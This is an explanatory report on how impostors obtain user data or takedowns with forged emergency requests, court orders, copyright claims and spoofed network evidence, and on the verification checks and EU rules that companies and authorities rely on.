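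Some sellers of fake emergency requests have tried to exploit Kodex's reputation by offering accounts there that they say they hacked or opened fraudulently. A few have shared partly blacked-out screenshots of police accounts on Kodex. The screenshots suggest that some people gained access, but not that any company gave them data. Donahue replied that an official email address may be enough to create an account but does not guarantee that its user can send anything.

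Kodex later restricted the devices that account holders can use. This makes a stolen password less useful, because a buyer who logs in from an unfamiliar computer should fail the check. The restriction doesn't stop an impostor who opened the account, if Kodex accepted the impostor's own device at the start. A thief who takes over the account of an officer with years of valid requests also inherits that officer's high score, at least until the requests begin to look odd. Donahue has also warned that an impostor may begin with a modest request to win a reviewer's trust.

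Kodex estimates that over 80% of the companies in its count still accept emergency requests by email. Kodex sells an alternative to email, so the figure deserves some caution, but the policies of individual companies make it believable. For now, a forger whom Kodex turns away can try a company that doesn't use it.

### The Google and DEA portals

In September 2025 Google confirmed that someone had opened a fraudulent account in its portal for police requests. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had posted a screenshot of what appeared to be Google's automatic email confirming the new account. Google said it had disabled the account and nobody had used it to make requests or access data, according to TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal*.

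The failure came at registration. TechRadar noted that an agency email address alone should not have been enough to register, because Google has to approve each user, so either the approval process was flawed or the group had impersonated someone convincingly. Google did not say which in its statement. Calling the agency before approval would probably have exposed an applicant using an officer's name without the officer's knowledge. Paganini (2025) reported in *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* that the group also claimed access to an FBI system for background checks. The FBI declined to comment.

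Even if the group had sent a request, the account would not have given it direct access to Google's databases. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* state that the legal team reviews every request and that governments have no direct access to user data. A forged request sent through the account would have appeared to have prior approval, which helps an impostor, particularly in an emergency, but the reviewer could still have refused it.

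Hackers who entered a US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) portal in 2022 did not have to get past a reviewer. The DEA runs the portal for federal, state and local police to search and share intelligence. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that vetted users could reach data marked as sensitive to law enforcement, and a system for tracing property such as cars, boats and houses that the agency believed was bought with drug money. The Justice Department alleged that two members of a group called ViLE got in with a police officer's login.

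ViLE collected personal information about its victims and threatened to publish it unless they paid. With access to the portal, its members no longer had to deceive a company with a forged request. A company's response team can ask why an officer wants a record, but a database open to thousands of officers relies on its login and on monitoring of their searches. Prosecutors described the portal as password-protected. If it required only a password, a registered device or a second login step would probably have kept the pair out.

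In 2025, a federal court in Brooklyn sentenced the two men to 27 and 25 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft*. Their case complicates the usual advice to move police requests from email to portals. A portal concentrates access behind an account, so that account has to be much harder to steal than a mailbox.

### Senator Wyden's proposal for signed court orders

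Senator Ron Wyden's Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act is meant to authenticate the document instead of the sender's account. Wyden and other senators introduced the bill in July 2021, after forgers had used fake court orders to obtain illegal wiretaps, among other things. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that it would require courts to sign certain orders digitally and would fund state and tribal courts to adopt signature technology that meets NIST's standards. Kodex says in its guide that the bill has not passed.

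The bill could help companies detect forgeries like the warrant sent to Verizon. The forger used a real judge's name, but he could not have produced that court's digital signature. The benefit would arrive slowly, however. While some courts still sent unsigned orders, a missing signature would prove little unless Verizon knew which courts had switched to signing.

The main objection remains that the bill would not cover emergency data requests. Congress could extend the idea by giving police officers signing keys. One reader of the Krebs article objected that an impostor who had taken over an officer's account would send requests with valid signatures. Another replied that if the key were on a smart card that the officer unlocks with a PIN, someone who stole only the email password could not sign anything. The reply is right about the technology, but somebody would have to issue cards to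 officers in every US agency and cancel them when officers leave or lose their cards.

Foreign police would remain a problem because Congress can't make them sign their requests. Wyden said in March 2022 that he was particularly troubled by forged requests from compromised foreign agencies, and one seller at the time was offering email accounts from an Indian police department and a ministry in the United Arab Emirates. Congress could forbid US companies to answer unsigned requests, but that would block genuine officers in any country without a compatible system. Wyden also asked technology companies and federal agencies how often hackers abused emergency requests, which suggests that he, too, lacked the figures needed to weigh that drawback.

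### The cost of delay

Companies respond to calls for stricter checks by saying that delays can kill people. This is a serious argument, given the emergencies behind the requests. Verizon lists hostage situations, bomb threats and searches for missing children and elderly people, and T-Mobile adds suicide threats. Apple keeps a team available around the clock for such requests.

The risk of delay is a stronger argument against some checks than others. Requiring a portal account during an emergency could lock an unregistered officer out for hours. A callback need not delay the response if one employee calls the agency while another finds the data. The company could also give urgent information, such as a phone's location, to the agency's duty desk over its published number, combining the callback and the disclosure in one call. An impostor writing from a compromised police account would then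 get nothing, and the real police would learn that someone was misusing the account.

A company can't confirm a request by calling an agency that has nobody on duty. A US carrier might instead try the county sheriff or the state police, who could send a car as well as confirm the officer's name, but a platform with a request from a small force abroad may have no equivalent to call. Companies' own arrangements also cause some delays. In 2024 Google told officers that it reviewed emergency submissions only during weekday office hours, and that outside those hours they should also telephone and leave a voicemail.

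The legal risk is little help to companies deciding how long to wait before answering a request. Kodex describes their liability for answering a false emergency data request as unsettled. Plaintiffs have argued that a company that skips required verification steps has not acted in good faith. The carriers' transparency reports do not show how much verification is reasonable either. They count requests but do not record how long staff spent on them, how often a callback failed or whether anyone was harmed while the company was checking.

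## Forged takedown demands against websites and network services

A wrongful takedown is often easier to notice than a wrongful disclosure of data, because a website's owner can see that the site is gone. It is also easier to attempt, because search engines, web hosts and social media platforms take complaints from almost anybody, while emergency data requests have to look as if they come from the police. Someone who wants a page removed may forge a court order, pose as a person with a right to complain, or fabricate evidence so that an honest stranger complains. A company can expose a forged order by checking with the court, and an impostor by contacting the person being impersonated. Neither check detects fabricated evidence, because the complainant is genuine and believes the evidence.

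### Forged court orders

In 2016 Google received a forged judgment, supposedly from a court in Miami-Dade County, Florida, declaring a news article about the company MergeworthRX libellous. The sender asked Google to remove the article from its search results, and Google did. The company had never sued the reporter, and the case number belonged to a different lawsuit.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, opened his study of such schemes with this case (Volokh, 2021, *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*). He reprinted the introduction on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, in the post *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*. A page that Google drops from its results is still online, but few people will find it. Even a genuine judgment against the reporter would not have obliged Google to act, but Google often honours such judgments out of respect for the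 courts and because its users presumably want true information. Volokh believes this well-meant policy prompted a rash of forgeries, some homemade and others produced by paid "reputation management" companies.

He examined US libel orders that people had submitted to Google between 2012 and mid-October 2016. About 700 seemed legitimate. More than 200 others were forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious.

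| What Volokh found | Number | Would the court's records expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent forgeries | Over 90, including some from after October 2016 | Yes, because the court never issued the order |
| Real orders against defendants who may not have existed | Over 30 | No |
| Real orders based on a real person's apparently false claim to have written the page | Probably over 30 | No |
| Real orders from cases in which nobody seriously tried to find the defendant | About 60 | Sometimes, if the file describes the search |
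| Real orders aimed at official documents or news articles that the defendant had not written | About 10 | No, but the page itself would show another author |

Forgery was the most common scheme on the list and probably the least effective. Google seems to check most orders against court records, many of which are online, and Volokh thinks it ignored most of the forgeries as a result. A few got through, including the MergeworthRX judgment. It is unclear why that one did, since Miami-Dade County's records are online.

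Volokh found the forgeries through Lumen, a public archive associated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Google and other companies send Lumen copies of the takedown demands they receive, and it held about eleven million when Harvard Law School described his research. Copies of court orders in Lumen usually included a case number, which Volokh could look up in the court's files. If the number belonged to a different case, or the file contained no such order, he had good reason to suspect forgery. He told Harvard that without Lumen he would not have known about most of the cases.

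This method depends on open court records. When a court has sealed a file, as often happens when it clears someone's criminal record, a company that asks about an order may learn only that the file is sealed. Volokh suggests that courts let anyone who holds a copy of such an order confirm that it matches the original. The court would not have to reveal anything the person didn't already have.

Court records can also show that an order is false without showing who forged it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Forged U.K. Court Order Aimed at Vanishing Newspaper Article* describes an order supposedly from the UK Supreme Court that somebody sent to Google to suppress a Times article about an online pharmacy. The request was in the name of the pharmacy's owner, who denied sending it. He said he had offered a company £6,000 to clear his name but didn't know its methods. Someone speaking for the company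 also denied sending the request.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two past prosecutions for forged court orders in libel takedown cases* reports two convictions, including that of a record label owner who sent WordPress a forged order to remove a blogger's statements about him. Lumen (2017) reported in September that the Texas attorney general had sued a California company over a business model built on falsified court orders.

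### Real orders obtained by deceit

A dishonest plaintiff can avoid being caught by a docket check by deceiving the court instead of the search engine. In the fake-defendant cases, the court received papers in which the supposed author of a web page admitted libel and agreed to an order against the page. Judges have little reason to question a case in which both sides seem to agree. The resulting order was real, so a company that looked it up would find it in the court's files.

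A notary's stamp is meant to confirm who signed a document. In one case that The Volokh Conspiracy examined, both the defendant and the notary were fictitious. Volokh asked who would "verify the existence of the verifiers", a question that applies to any authenticating body.

Volokh and Paul Alan Levy, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Citizen, looked into a set of suspicious lawsuits in which the defendants had all quickly agreed to the orders. According to the ABA Journal's *Are lawsuits using fake defendants to get material removed from websites?*, 15 of the lawsuits gave addresses for the defendants, and a private investigator found none of the defendants at those addresses. In another example, Matthew Chan of Georgia posted a negative review of a dentist on Yelp. Months later, Yelp emailed him that it would remove the review because of a court order against him. Chan said nobody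 had ever sued him, and the order spelled the defendant's first name differently from his.

Yelp's email gave Chan a chance to object, which the court had not done. Volokh therefore advises companies to check the court record and then, if possible, ask the page's author whether the order is genuine. If the author has never heard of the lawsuit, that is good evidence of fraud. But an author who lost a genuine case might also deny knowing about it, so the company would still have to weigh the answer.

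Companies can make these checks because they are free to refuse. In *Hassell v. Bird*, the California Supreme Court held that a libel injunction cannot bind a website or search engine that was not a party to the case. Volokh argues that this freedom makes Google and Yelp the first line of defence against fraud, since they can ask for more documents and decline to act if they aren't satisfied. In 2021 Congress was considering a bill that would have removed a platform's immunity from libel claims if it ignored such an order, which would have made it much riskier to refuse a doubtful one. European law gives platforms less freedom when an order comes from a public authority.

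### The demand to block Archive.today

In late October 2025, according to the security news site CyberInsider, a French group called the Web Abuse Association Defense contacted AdGuard, a company that makes ad blockers. The group wanted AdGuard to block Archive.today, which lets people save copies of web pages. AdGuard also runs a DNS service, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use and can block a site by refusing to translate its name. The group said it fought child sexual abuse material and that the archive's operator had refused since 2023 to remove illegal content.

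According to AdGuard's *Behind the complaints*, the group sent what the company regarded as direct threats when AdGuard hesitated. AdGuard took legal advice and learned that French law might require it to respond and block the site, at least for users in France. This made the threat plausible even though the group was a private association with no court order.

AdGuard asked Archive.today, the accused site, whether it could remove the reported pages and whether it had refused to before. Archive.today replied within a few hours that it would remove the pages and had never received a complaint about them. AdGuard confirmed that the pages were gone.

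The group's documents did not support its story. In its first email, the group said its dealings with Archive.today began with a bailiff's report in 2023. (A French bailiff can officially record what a web page showed on a given day, but the record is not a ruling that the page was illegal.) The reports it sent to AdGuard dated from August 2025, and the association had been registered only that February or March. The registration date is weak evidence, since someone might have complained for years before founding an association. The absence of a 2023 report is more damaging, because the group had cited that report as the start of the dispute.

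Archive.today also gave AdGuard a similar complaint that another company had received in the name of a real lawyer. It appeared to come from an address that imitated the lawyer's own. AdGuard wrote to the lawyer to check, which is the right way to settle the matter, but had received no answer when it published its account, so the impersonation was still only a strong suspicion.

AdGuard established that the reported pages contained illegal material, that the archive removed them once AdGuard asked, and that the dates in the demand were inconsistent. It suspected, but did not show, that somebody had set up the association to hide behind it. It also found the timing suspicious because the FBI was seeking information about the archive's operator that autumn, but it could not connect the demand to the FBI's inquiry. The association has disputed AdGuard's account.

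Archive.today had an interest in denying that it had ignored earlier complaints, and AdGuard couldn't check the denial. Another reason for caution is that in 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Archive Today allegedly leads bizarre DDoS campaign against security blogger* reported allegations that the archive had directed an attack at a blogger who had written about its operator. But AdGuard didn't have to trust the archive about the removal, because anyone could see whether the pages were still there.

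The case counts against the idea that a company should ignore a complaint whose sender it cannot authenticate. The sender's story was doubtful, but the reported pages were illegal. AdGuard asked the archive to remove them, which dealt with the part of the complaint that AdGuard could verify without cutting French users off from the rest of the archive.

AdGuard said it would complain to the French police. The law it cited sets a penalty of up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine for people who knowingly and falsely report content as illegal. Since the reported content was illegal, that offence may not cover a lie about who was complaining or what had happened in 2023.

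### Paid copyright claims

Impostors can also request takedowns by falsely claiming copyright, which requires neither a court order nor a threatening letter. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), copyright owners can ask online services to remove infringing material. Volokh reported on The Volokh Conspiracy that somebody had claimed to own his study of takedown fraud and asked Google to remove the law review's copy from its search results. Google refused. The blog also reported that in December 2021 someone made a similar claim against a court filing containing evidence about a reputation management operator, who had agreed to pay $71,000 in sanctions.

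In summer 2026 YouTube removed the whole channel of Monitori, a news outlet in Georgia, after claims against three of its videos. The videos concerned the luxury handbags of a politician's wife, judges under sanctions, and a tax change that benefited a businessman with government links. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists to which Monitori belongs, traced one of the claims in *'I terminated this channel'* (2026). A Monitori reporter wrote to the email address in YouTube's notice, posing as a customer who wanted a channel removed.

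The man who replied told her he worked from India, that his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000 and that he had taken down Monitori's channel. He said he did not know who had ordered it because the job had come through another supplier. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the claims for $380 a video. His prices and description of the trade are a seller's own account, but his offer to drop the claims for money makes it hard to believe he was an artist defending his work.

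YouTube restored the channel. Facebook removed Monitori's page days later over another false claim and restored it after Monitori objected. Instagram also removed the page of Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, and restored it after Radio Azattyq filed complaints. One of the claims against Radio Azattyq concerned a post about a Kazakh presidential decree, and reporters traced the supposed copyright owner to a gamer in Pakistan. A reviewer who had compared the claimant with the post would have had good reason to ask for proof of ownership.

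Some impostors pose as the victim of the alleged copying. In *Frivolous Google copyright claims ‘censor’ Investigate Europe gambling exposé* (Peigné, 2025), the journalism group Investigate Europe reported that impostors had filed 39 complaints with Google in its name, accusing its publishing partners of copying its work on unlicensed casinos. Google removed partners' articles in Malta, Poland, Greece and Estonia from its search results. Google could have identified all 39 complaints as forgeries by writing to Investigate Europe at its published address. Other complainants supported their claims with backdated copies of the articles.

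Google told Investigate Europe that it uses automated and human review to find fraudulent claims, that it knows about backdating, and that publishers can contest a removal. The partners contested the removals and got their articles back, but more false claims soon followed. A company that restores a page without recording which kind of claim was false may have to repeat the work each time a similar claim arrives.

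### Forged evidence against Tor servers

In October 2024 an unknown attacker tricked organisations into complaining about servers that had done nothing wrong. The servers were part of Tor, a network that hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through volunteer-run computers called relays. Complaints about the servers that keep Tor's list of relays began on 20 October, and complaints about ordinary relays followed. Each complaint alleged that a Tor server had been probing other networks for ways in.

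The attacker created the false evidence by sending connection attempts to many networks under the addresses of Tor servers. This is possible because a sender can put a false source address on internet data, like a false return address on an envelope. Security systems on the receiving networks recorded what looked like attempted break-ins, and some automatically sent complaints to the companies that hosted the Tor servers.

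The attacker never had to forge an order or impersonate a complainant. If a host had phoned the complaining organisation, its staff would have truthfully confirmed that they sent the complaint and that their logs showed the server's address. Someone who faked signs of an AI incident could likewise rely on an honest monitor to raise the alarm.

A better check was whether the two computers had exchanged data. Replies go to the real owner of an address, so an impostor who uses a false source address normally can't complete a connection. The complaining organisations could have reported only completed connections, and the hosts could have checked whether any of the traffic had left the accused server. Network providers can also stop false addresses by blocking outgoing data that doesn't carry one of their customers' addresses. Engineers have recommended this since 1998, but some providers still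 don't do it.

Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator who blogs as delroth (2024), received a complaint shortly after one in the morning on 29 October. His host, Hetzner, had forwarded it automatically and expected him to check it. Bourdon had investigated infected servers before, but after an hour or two he had found nothing wrong, and he noted that "it's always hard to prove a negative". At about four he noticed other computers answering connection attempts that his server had never made. His relays in two other countries were receiving the same answers.

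Bourdon wrote to other operators in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* (2024) that Hetzner's legal team told him the next day that it did not usually act on reports of this kind. CyberInsider's *Tor relays targeted in IP spoofing campaign causing widespread disruptions* reported that some other hosts had shut down servers and closed operators' accounts. *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024), by the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, observed that hosts usually take a server down after a few notices and mostly allow no appeal.

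Volunteers and the security company GreyNoise helped find the source of the false traffic, and that source was offline by 7 November. According to the Tor Project's account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the attack took only a few relays offline temporarily and had no effect on Tor's users. The headline about widespread disruption therefore overstates the damage to the network, though some operators fared badly.

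Tor relay operators described their losses in replies to *Update: Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (gus, 2024), an announcement on their mailing list. One had lost ten rented servers at once and recovered two, but thought the host might have had other reasons for closing them. Another said that a host had shut down a relay without notice. A third noted that most operators were not on the list and asked how many relays had actually gone offline. These losses may have had little effect on the whole network, because Tor can route traffic around a missing relay, but a small website would have gone offline if it had lost its only server.

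### How long the mistakes lasted

Hosts and platforms reversed some wrong takedowns within days, but the accused usually had to show that the complaint was false. A dispute involving the games site itch.io is a useful comparison, although the companies behind the complaint were real and nobody has shown that they lied. In December 2024 itch.io lost its domain after a brand protection company working for the toy maker Funko reported a page on the site for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or other details). According to Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline*, the site's founder said the registrar, the company that had registered its domain, ignored his response. Funko and its contractor blamed the registrar.

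The other dispute concerns HaveIBeenFlocked, a website critical of Flock, which sells surveillance cameras to police. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock's Censorship Gambit Fails at Cloudflare (Part V)* (2026) reports that a contractor for Flock complained to the site's host, Cloudflare, which put a phishing warning in front of the site. 404 Media's *The Rise of Anti-Flock Influencers Who Make Things Up for Clout* confirms that Flock repeatedly tried to get the site's hosting revoked.

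| Case | Time to discovery or reversal | Who had to disprove the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Archive.today, 2025 | Reply within hours | AdGuard investigated the complaint itself |
| itch.io, 2024 | Back after several hours | The site's founder |
| Monitori's YouTube channel, 2026 | Back within about a week | Monitori |
| HaveIBeenFlocked, 2025 to 2026 | Warning removed after 23 days | The site, through an appeal |
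| Tor servers, 2024 | Source shut down after 18 days; some servers still offline | The volunteers who ran them |

The time for itch.io comes from GamesHub's *Itch.io back online after alleged Funko-inspired takedown*. Five cases are too few to show which kind of deception lasts longest, and owners who never got their sites back may be less likely to appear in the news. The cases do suggest that the result depends heavily on the host. HaveIBeenFlocked moved to Hetzner during its appeal, and when the contractor complained there too, Hetzner left the site online while it reviewed the complaint.

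Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at Citizen Lab in Toronto, told OCCRP that platforms accept copyright claims on superficial evidence and leave the victims to disprove them. The burden is heaviest for people who don't know they have been accused. A publisher may not notice for weeks that Google has dropped an article from its search results, since the page still works. With a forged court order, most of the work falls on the company that receives it, which can look up the case before acting.

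### Why hosts act quickly

Hosts have good reasons to act before they are certain. A phishing page can collect passwords for as long as it is online, and a server infected with malicious software can attack other computers. Bourdon at first thought that the complaint pointed to an infection and that he had to act quickly. If the evidence had been real, a week's delay would have left other people exposed to attack, whereas most websites can survive a few hours offline.

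Victims of impersonation also depend on registrars acting quickly on complaints. EU DisinfoLab (2024), which studies disinformation, directs people whose names or brands are abused in a domain to the registrar's complaint channel, and recommends a tool that automatically sends reports of phishing and malware to the right company. Requiring a court order for every complaint would mainly help the owners of fake bank websites.

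Careful review takes a lot of labor because there are so many complaints. Ibosiola, Castro and colleagues studied complaints that covered more than a billion web addresses. Reviewing a billion addresses at five minutes each would take one person more than 9,000 years of continuous work. Companies can group complaints and automate much of the review, but they can't have a lawyer look at every page.

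Urgency is a better reason to remove a single page than to suspend a whole domain. ARTICLE 19 (2026), an organisation that campaigns for free expression, interviewed 35 people from domain companies, industry associations and civil society groups. Many of them regarded suspending a domain as a last resort because it takes down every page on the site and its email. A host can remove one page or disconnect one server. ARTICLE 19 therefore recommends starting with the companies closest to the content and involving domain companies only if those fail to act.

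Some domain companies act immediately on reports from organisations they have approved in advance, such as child protection groups. This saves time and hinders anonymous impostors, but a forged report in an approved group's name would be unusually dangerous. Few domain companies let the owner of a suspended site appeal, and one person told ARTICLE 19 that nothing in their contracts with ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, requires them to. For a company that wants to act first and investigate later, allowing appeals is the protection that takes the least work, because the company only has to examine the cases where somebody objects.

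Floods of false complaints also make hosts more likely to ignore true ones. In *A plea to ignore abuse reports*, a November 2024 discussion among network operators, one participant said that large hosts received too many worthless automated reports to investigate them. He discarded all mail from networks that never answered his requests for more information. He said this left him able to handle real reports, but it could also make him miss a correct warning about an infected server from a network that had been too busy to reply.

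## Europe's one-hour removal orders and eight-hour data orders

Two European Union laws give web hosts much less freedom to refuse or postpone a public authority's demand than they usually have with a private complaint they doubt. One requires hosts to remove terrorist content within an hour, and the other requires online services to hand over user data within eight hours in an emergency. Unlike the US law on emergency data requests, both require authorities to send orders in a way that lets the company authenticate the sender. Orders from abroad are the hardest to check, because the company may never have dealt with the authority before.

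### The one-hour removal order

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), usually called the Terrorist Content Online Regulation, has applied since June 2022. It covers companies that store users' material and show it to the public, such as social networks and video sites. It does not cover email, private messaging, domain registrars or DNS services. A DNS service like AdGuard's could therefore refuse a removal order that cites this law without investigating who sent it.

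Each country designates the authorities that may issue removal orders. Most are police or intelligence agencies, according to *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. An authority that has never sent an order to a particular host must explain the procedure and deadlines at least 12 hours beforehand, except in an emergency. It then sends the host's published contact point a standard form with the exact web address of the material and the reasons for removing it. The host has one hour from receipt to remove the material or block access to it throughout the EU. It must then tell the authority when it did so.

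The order must carry a date, a time stamp and an electronic signature. The authority must send it by a means that leaves a written record and lets the host authenticate the sender, such as secured email, a shared platform or the host's own portal. Under the standard form, the order needs no signature if it arrives through a channel that already guarantees its authenticity. This exception is sensible, but the host then depends entirely on the security of that channel, since anyone can copy the form from the regulation.

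The 12-hour notice is a host's best opportunity to call the authority back and agree on how its orders will arrive, because no deadline is running yet. An impostor can skip the notice by claiming an emergency, so an urgent order from an authority that has never contacted the host before deserves the most suspicion.

A host may postpone removal only if force majeure or a technical or operational problem that is not its fault prevents it from complying, or if the order contains manifest errors or lacks the information needed to carry it out. The hour then starts once the problem ends or the authority supplies the missing details.

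Doubt about the sender is not on the list. A host could argue that an unsigned order from an ordinary email address contains a manifest error, because the law requires either a signature or an authenticated channel. The argument would not apply to an order that has all the required features but seems odd. Ignoring a forged order breaks no rule, because the order has no legal force, but the host can't know it is forged until it has finished checking.

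The penalties give hosts a reason to obey an order before verifying it. Countries set their own penalties, but must provide for fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for hosts that systematically or persistently miss the deadline. The regulation does not tell countries to punish hosts for obeying a forged order. Authorities must consider the host's size and degree of fault, so one late removal while the host calls back to check the order seems unlikely to bring a fine near the maximum, though a small company may still not want to take the risk.

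### How hosts cope with the deadline

FRA interviewed 62 experts from authorities, hosting companies, universities and civil society. One host said it always removed the material first and reviewed it afterwards, and another said it would remove it within minutes. Some large hosts try to assess the material first but find an hour too short. They often want the authority to explain its reasoning, but mostly have to remove the material before they get an answer.

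FRA found that smaller hosts, and those without expertise in fundamental rights, were particularly likely to defer to the authorities. One expert from a hosting company said the threat of fines encourages a "better safe than sorry" attitude in small providers. FRA cautions that its interviews do not represent all hosts. The experts were worried about genuine orders against lawful material, not about impostors, but a host that removes material within minutes also has no time to call the authority back and check that the order is real.

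Authorities told FRA that nearly 90% of removal orders led to removal. Some considered a delay of up to 24 hours acceptable, although the law allows one hour, and others had seen delays from 15 minutes to a couple of days. Experts from universities and civil society added that an authority sometimes collects several items and sends the orders in a batch, all due within the same hour. An authority with time to assemble a batch can usually also give the host ten minutes to check the orders by phone.

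Some interviewees doubted that all terrorist material needs to be removed within an hour, though they accepted the deadline for footage of attacks, which spreads quickly. FRA notes that in 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a similar one-hour rule because it infringed free speech.

Authorities can send removal orders through PERCI, a platform that Europol, the EU's police agency, has run since July 2023. The regulation allows but does not require countries and hosts to use Europol's tools to send and answer orders. Europol told FRA that about 84% of the orders issued through PERCI up to March 2025 concerned jihadist content and about 13% concerned right-wing extremist content. National authorities must publish annual totals for these orders, including how many led to removal.

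Because PERCI is voluntary, a host can't assume that an order sent by other means is a forgery. But it can record how each authority normally sends its orders. If an authority has always used PERCI, an emailed order in its name should prompt a callback.

Authorities also send hosts referrals, which point out material and leave the host to decide whether it breaks the host's own rules. FRA found that authorities often consider referrals more practical than removal orders. A referral should be easier to forge than a removal order, because the regulation doesn't require it to have a signature or use the standard form. But it has no one-hour deadline, so the host has time to check who sent it. Some of FRA's interviewees feared that hosts remove material after a referral without meaningfully assessing it, to avoid a removal order later.

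### Checking a foreign order within an hour

A host can probably authenticate a foreign order within an hour if it arrives during office hours. The European Commission keeps a public online register of the authorities that may issue removal orders, with a contact point for each that the host can use for a callback. The host can also use the register to check authorisation, because a police force that is not listed has no power to issue a removal order.

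The host can also check an order with the authority in its own country. When an authority sends an order abroad, it must at the same time send a copy to the authority in the country where the host has its main office or legal representative. If a host in Dublin receives an order from Madrid, the Irish authority should already have a copy. If an impostor wrote only to the host, the host would discover the forgery by calling the Irish authority. An impostor who also sent the copy would have to deceive that authority, which can easily contact its Spanish counterpart.

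These checks may fail at night, when the authority's contact point or a small host may have nobody on duty. Under the regulation, hosts exposed to terrorist content should be reachable at any time, but the authorities' own contact points don't have to be.

The authority in the host's country can also review the order itself within 72 hours, and the host or the user can request a review within 48 hours. If the authority finds a serious breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order loses effect and the host must restore the material. The review would presumably expose a forgery too, but the material might have been offline for days by then.

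If nobody answers the phone, a host could reasonably remove the material and keep checking. The regulation requires the host to keep a copy for six months, so it can restore the page later. Leaving up a genuine video of an attack in progress could do more harm than taking down a lawful page overnight.

The confirmation that a host must send after removing material could also expose a forgery. If the host sends it to the contact point in the public register, the real authority learns about an order it never issued, but a reply to the address on the form may go to the impostor. The confirmation matters most when the order forbids the host to tell the user about the removal, which authorities can initially require for up to six weeks. The user may notice that the page is gone, but won't know there is an order to challenge.

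### The eight-hour data order

A company can't undo giving user data to an impostor the way it can restore a removed page. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, has applied since 18 August 2026. It allows an authority in one EU country to order a company's office or legal representative in another to produce data, without first going through the authorities there. Companies normally have ten days to comply. Judge-Raza (2026), in *EU e-Evidence*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, explains that they have eight hours in an emergency, defined as an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, or to critical infrastructure.

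The law covers services such as messaging, cloud storage, online marketplaces and games. *The e-Evidence Regulation and its fundamental changes for cross-border interaction* (2025), from EuroISPA, the European association of internet providers, points out that the law does not exempt small companies. The law excludes financial services, so it may not do much for customers of companies like Revolut.

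Judges and courts may issue orders for any data the law covers, while prosecutors may issue them only for data that identifies a user, such as a name, a home address or the IP address behind an account. Police and other investigators need a judge to validate their orders, although a prosecutor can validate those for identifying data. In an emergency, police may send an order for identifying data before it is validated if their national law allows this in a similar domestic case. They must obtain validation within 48 hours or withdraw the order.

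This exception leaves much the same gap as a US emergency data request, because it covers the kinds of details that Apple and Meta gave out in 2021. An impostor would not ask a judge to validate a false order. Software could raise an alarm if no validation arrived within 48 hours, but a company that met the eight-hour deadline would have sent the data at least 40 hours earlier.

A company that hesitates over a suspicious order does not face an immediate fine. Judge-Raza explains that penalties, which can reach 2% of worldwide turnover, follow an enforcement process run by the authority in the country where the company's office or representative is based. For a company with a representative in Ireland, that is the Irish central authority, which a forger would be unlikely to want involved. US companies have another reason to check orders closely, because the Stored Communications Act may forbid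 them to disclose message contents even under a valid European order.

### The electronic system and its gaps

Authorities are supposed to send these orders through a closed electronic system, which Agence Europe's *Implementing e-Evidence package* calls JUDEX. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1550* (2025) sets the technical rules. An official logs in to a national system or to software supplied by the European Commission. The order travels through secure gateways to the company, where staff collect it on a website or receive it through a direct link to their own software. The system must authenticate users and connected computers, and keep proof of where each message came from.

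A central database lists the authorities that may take part and gives information about the limits of their powers. This could help a company that doesn't know which officials in another country may issue an order, but the rules give authorities, not companies, direct access to the database. Companies therefore rely on the system to authenticate senders by checking their powers.

Each country must aim to keep its part of the system available 98% of the time over a year, not counting scheduled maintenance, which allows for about seven days of breakdowns. When the system can't carry an order, the authority may send it another way that is fast and secure and lets the recipient verify that the order is authentic. The authority must also record the transmission in its own national system, with a case number, the time, the sender and the recipient. A company that doubts an emailed order could call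 the authority and ask it to find this record, which wouldn't exist for a forged email.

Many countries were not ready when the law took effect. In March 2026 the Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not fully adopted the national rules required by a companion directive, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence framework goes live in August* (2026). *The E-Evidence Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Noerr, says, citing the Commission's overview, that Germany was one of three states implementing the requirements on 20 August. Another law firm, Heuking (2026), reported that Germany's gateway had been operational since 18 August.

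In late September, German and Italian judges could use the new orders, but French magistrates could not because France had not passed the necessary law, according to Loupia's *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* (2026). The regulation does not bind Denmark. Judges and prosecutors were still adapting in late November, when they met for two days to discuss the new rules, according to Eurojust's *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence*.

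It is harder to establish which companies had connected. Heuking reported that the German government had originally expected the law to cover about 9,000 providers, and Noerr warned that many businesses might not yet know about their duties. In a letter to the Commission, EuroISPA (2025) estimated that connecting could take a few months for a company that adapted existing systems and over two years for one that built new ones. A small company can use the website instead and doesn't need its own system.

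The deadlines apply even where the system is not ready. Judge-Raza tells companies to expect temporary channels and other workarounds, so they can't reject every order that arrives outside the system. They can at least check whether the sender's country can issue orders yet. In September, for example, an eight-hour order in the name of a French magistrate should have raised immediate doubt, because France had not yet passed its law. Once it does, this check will no longer work for French orders.

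### Forgeries inside and outside the closed system

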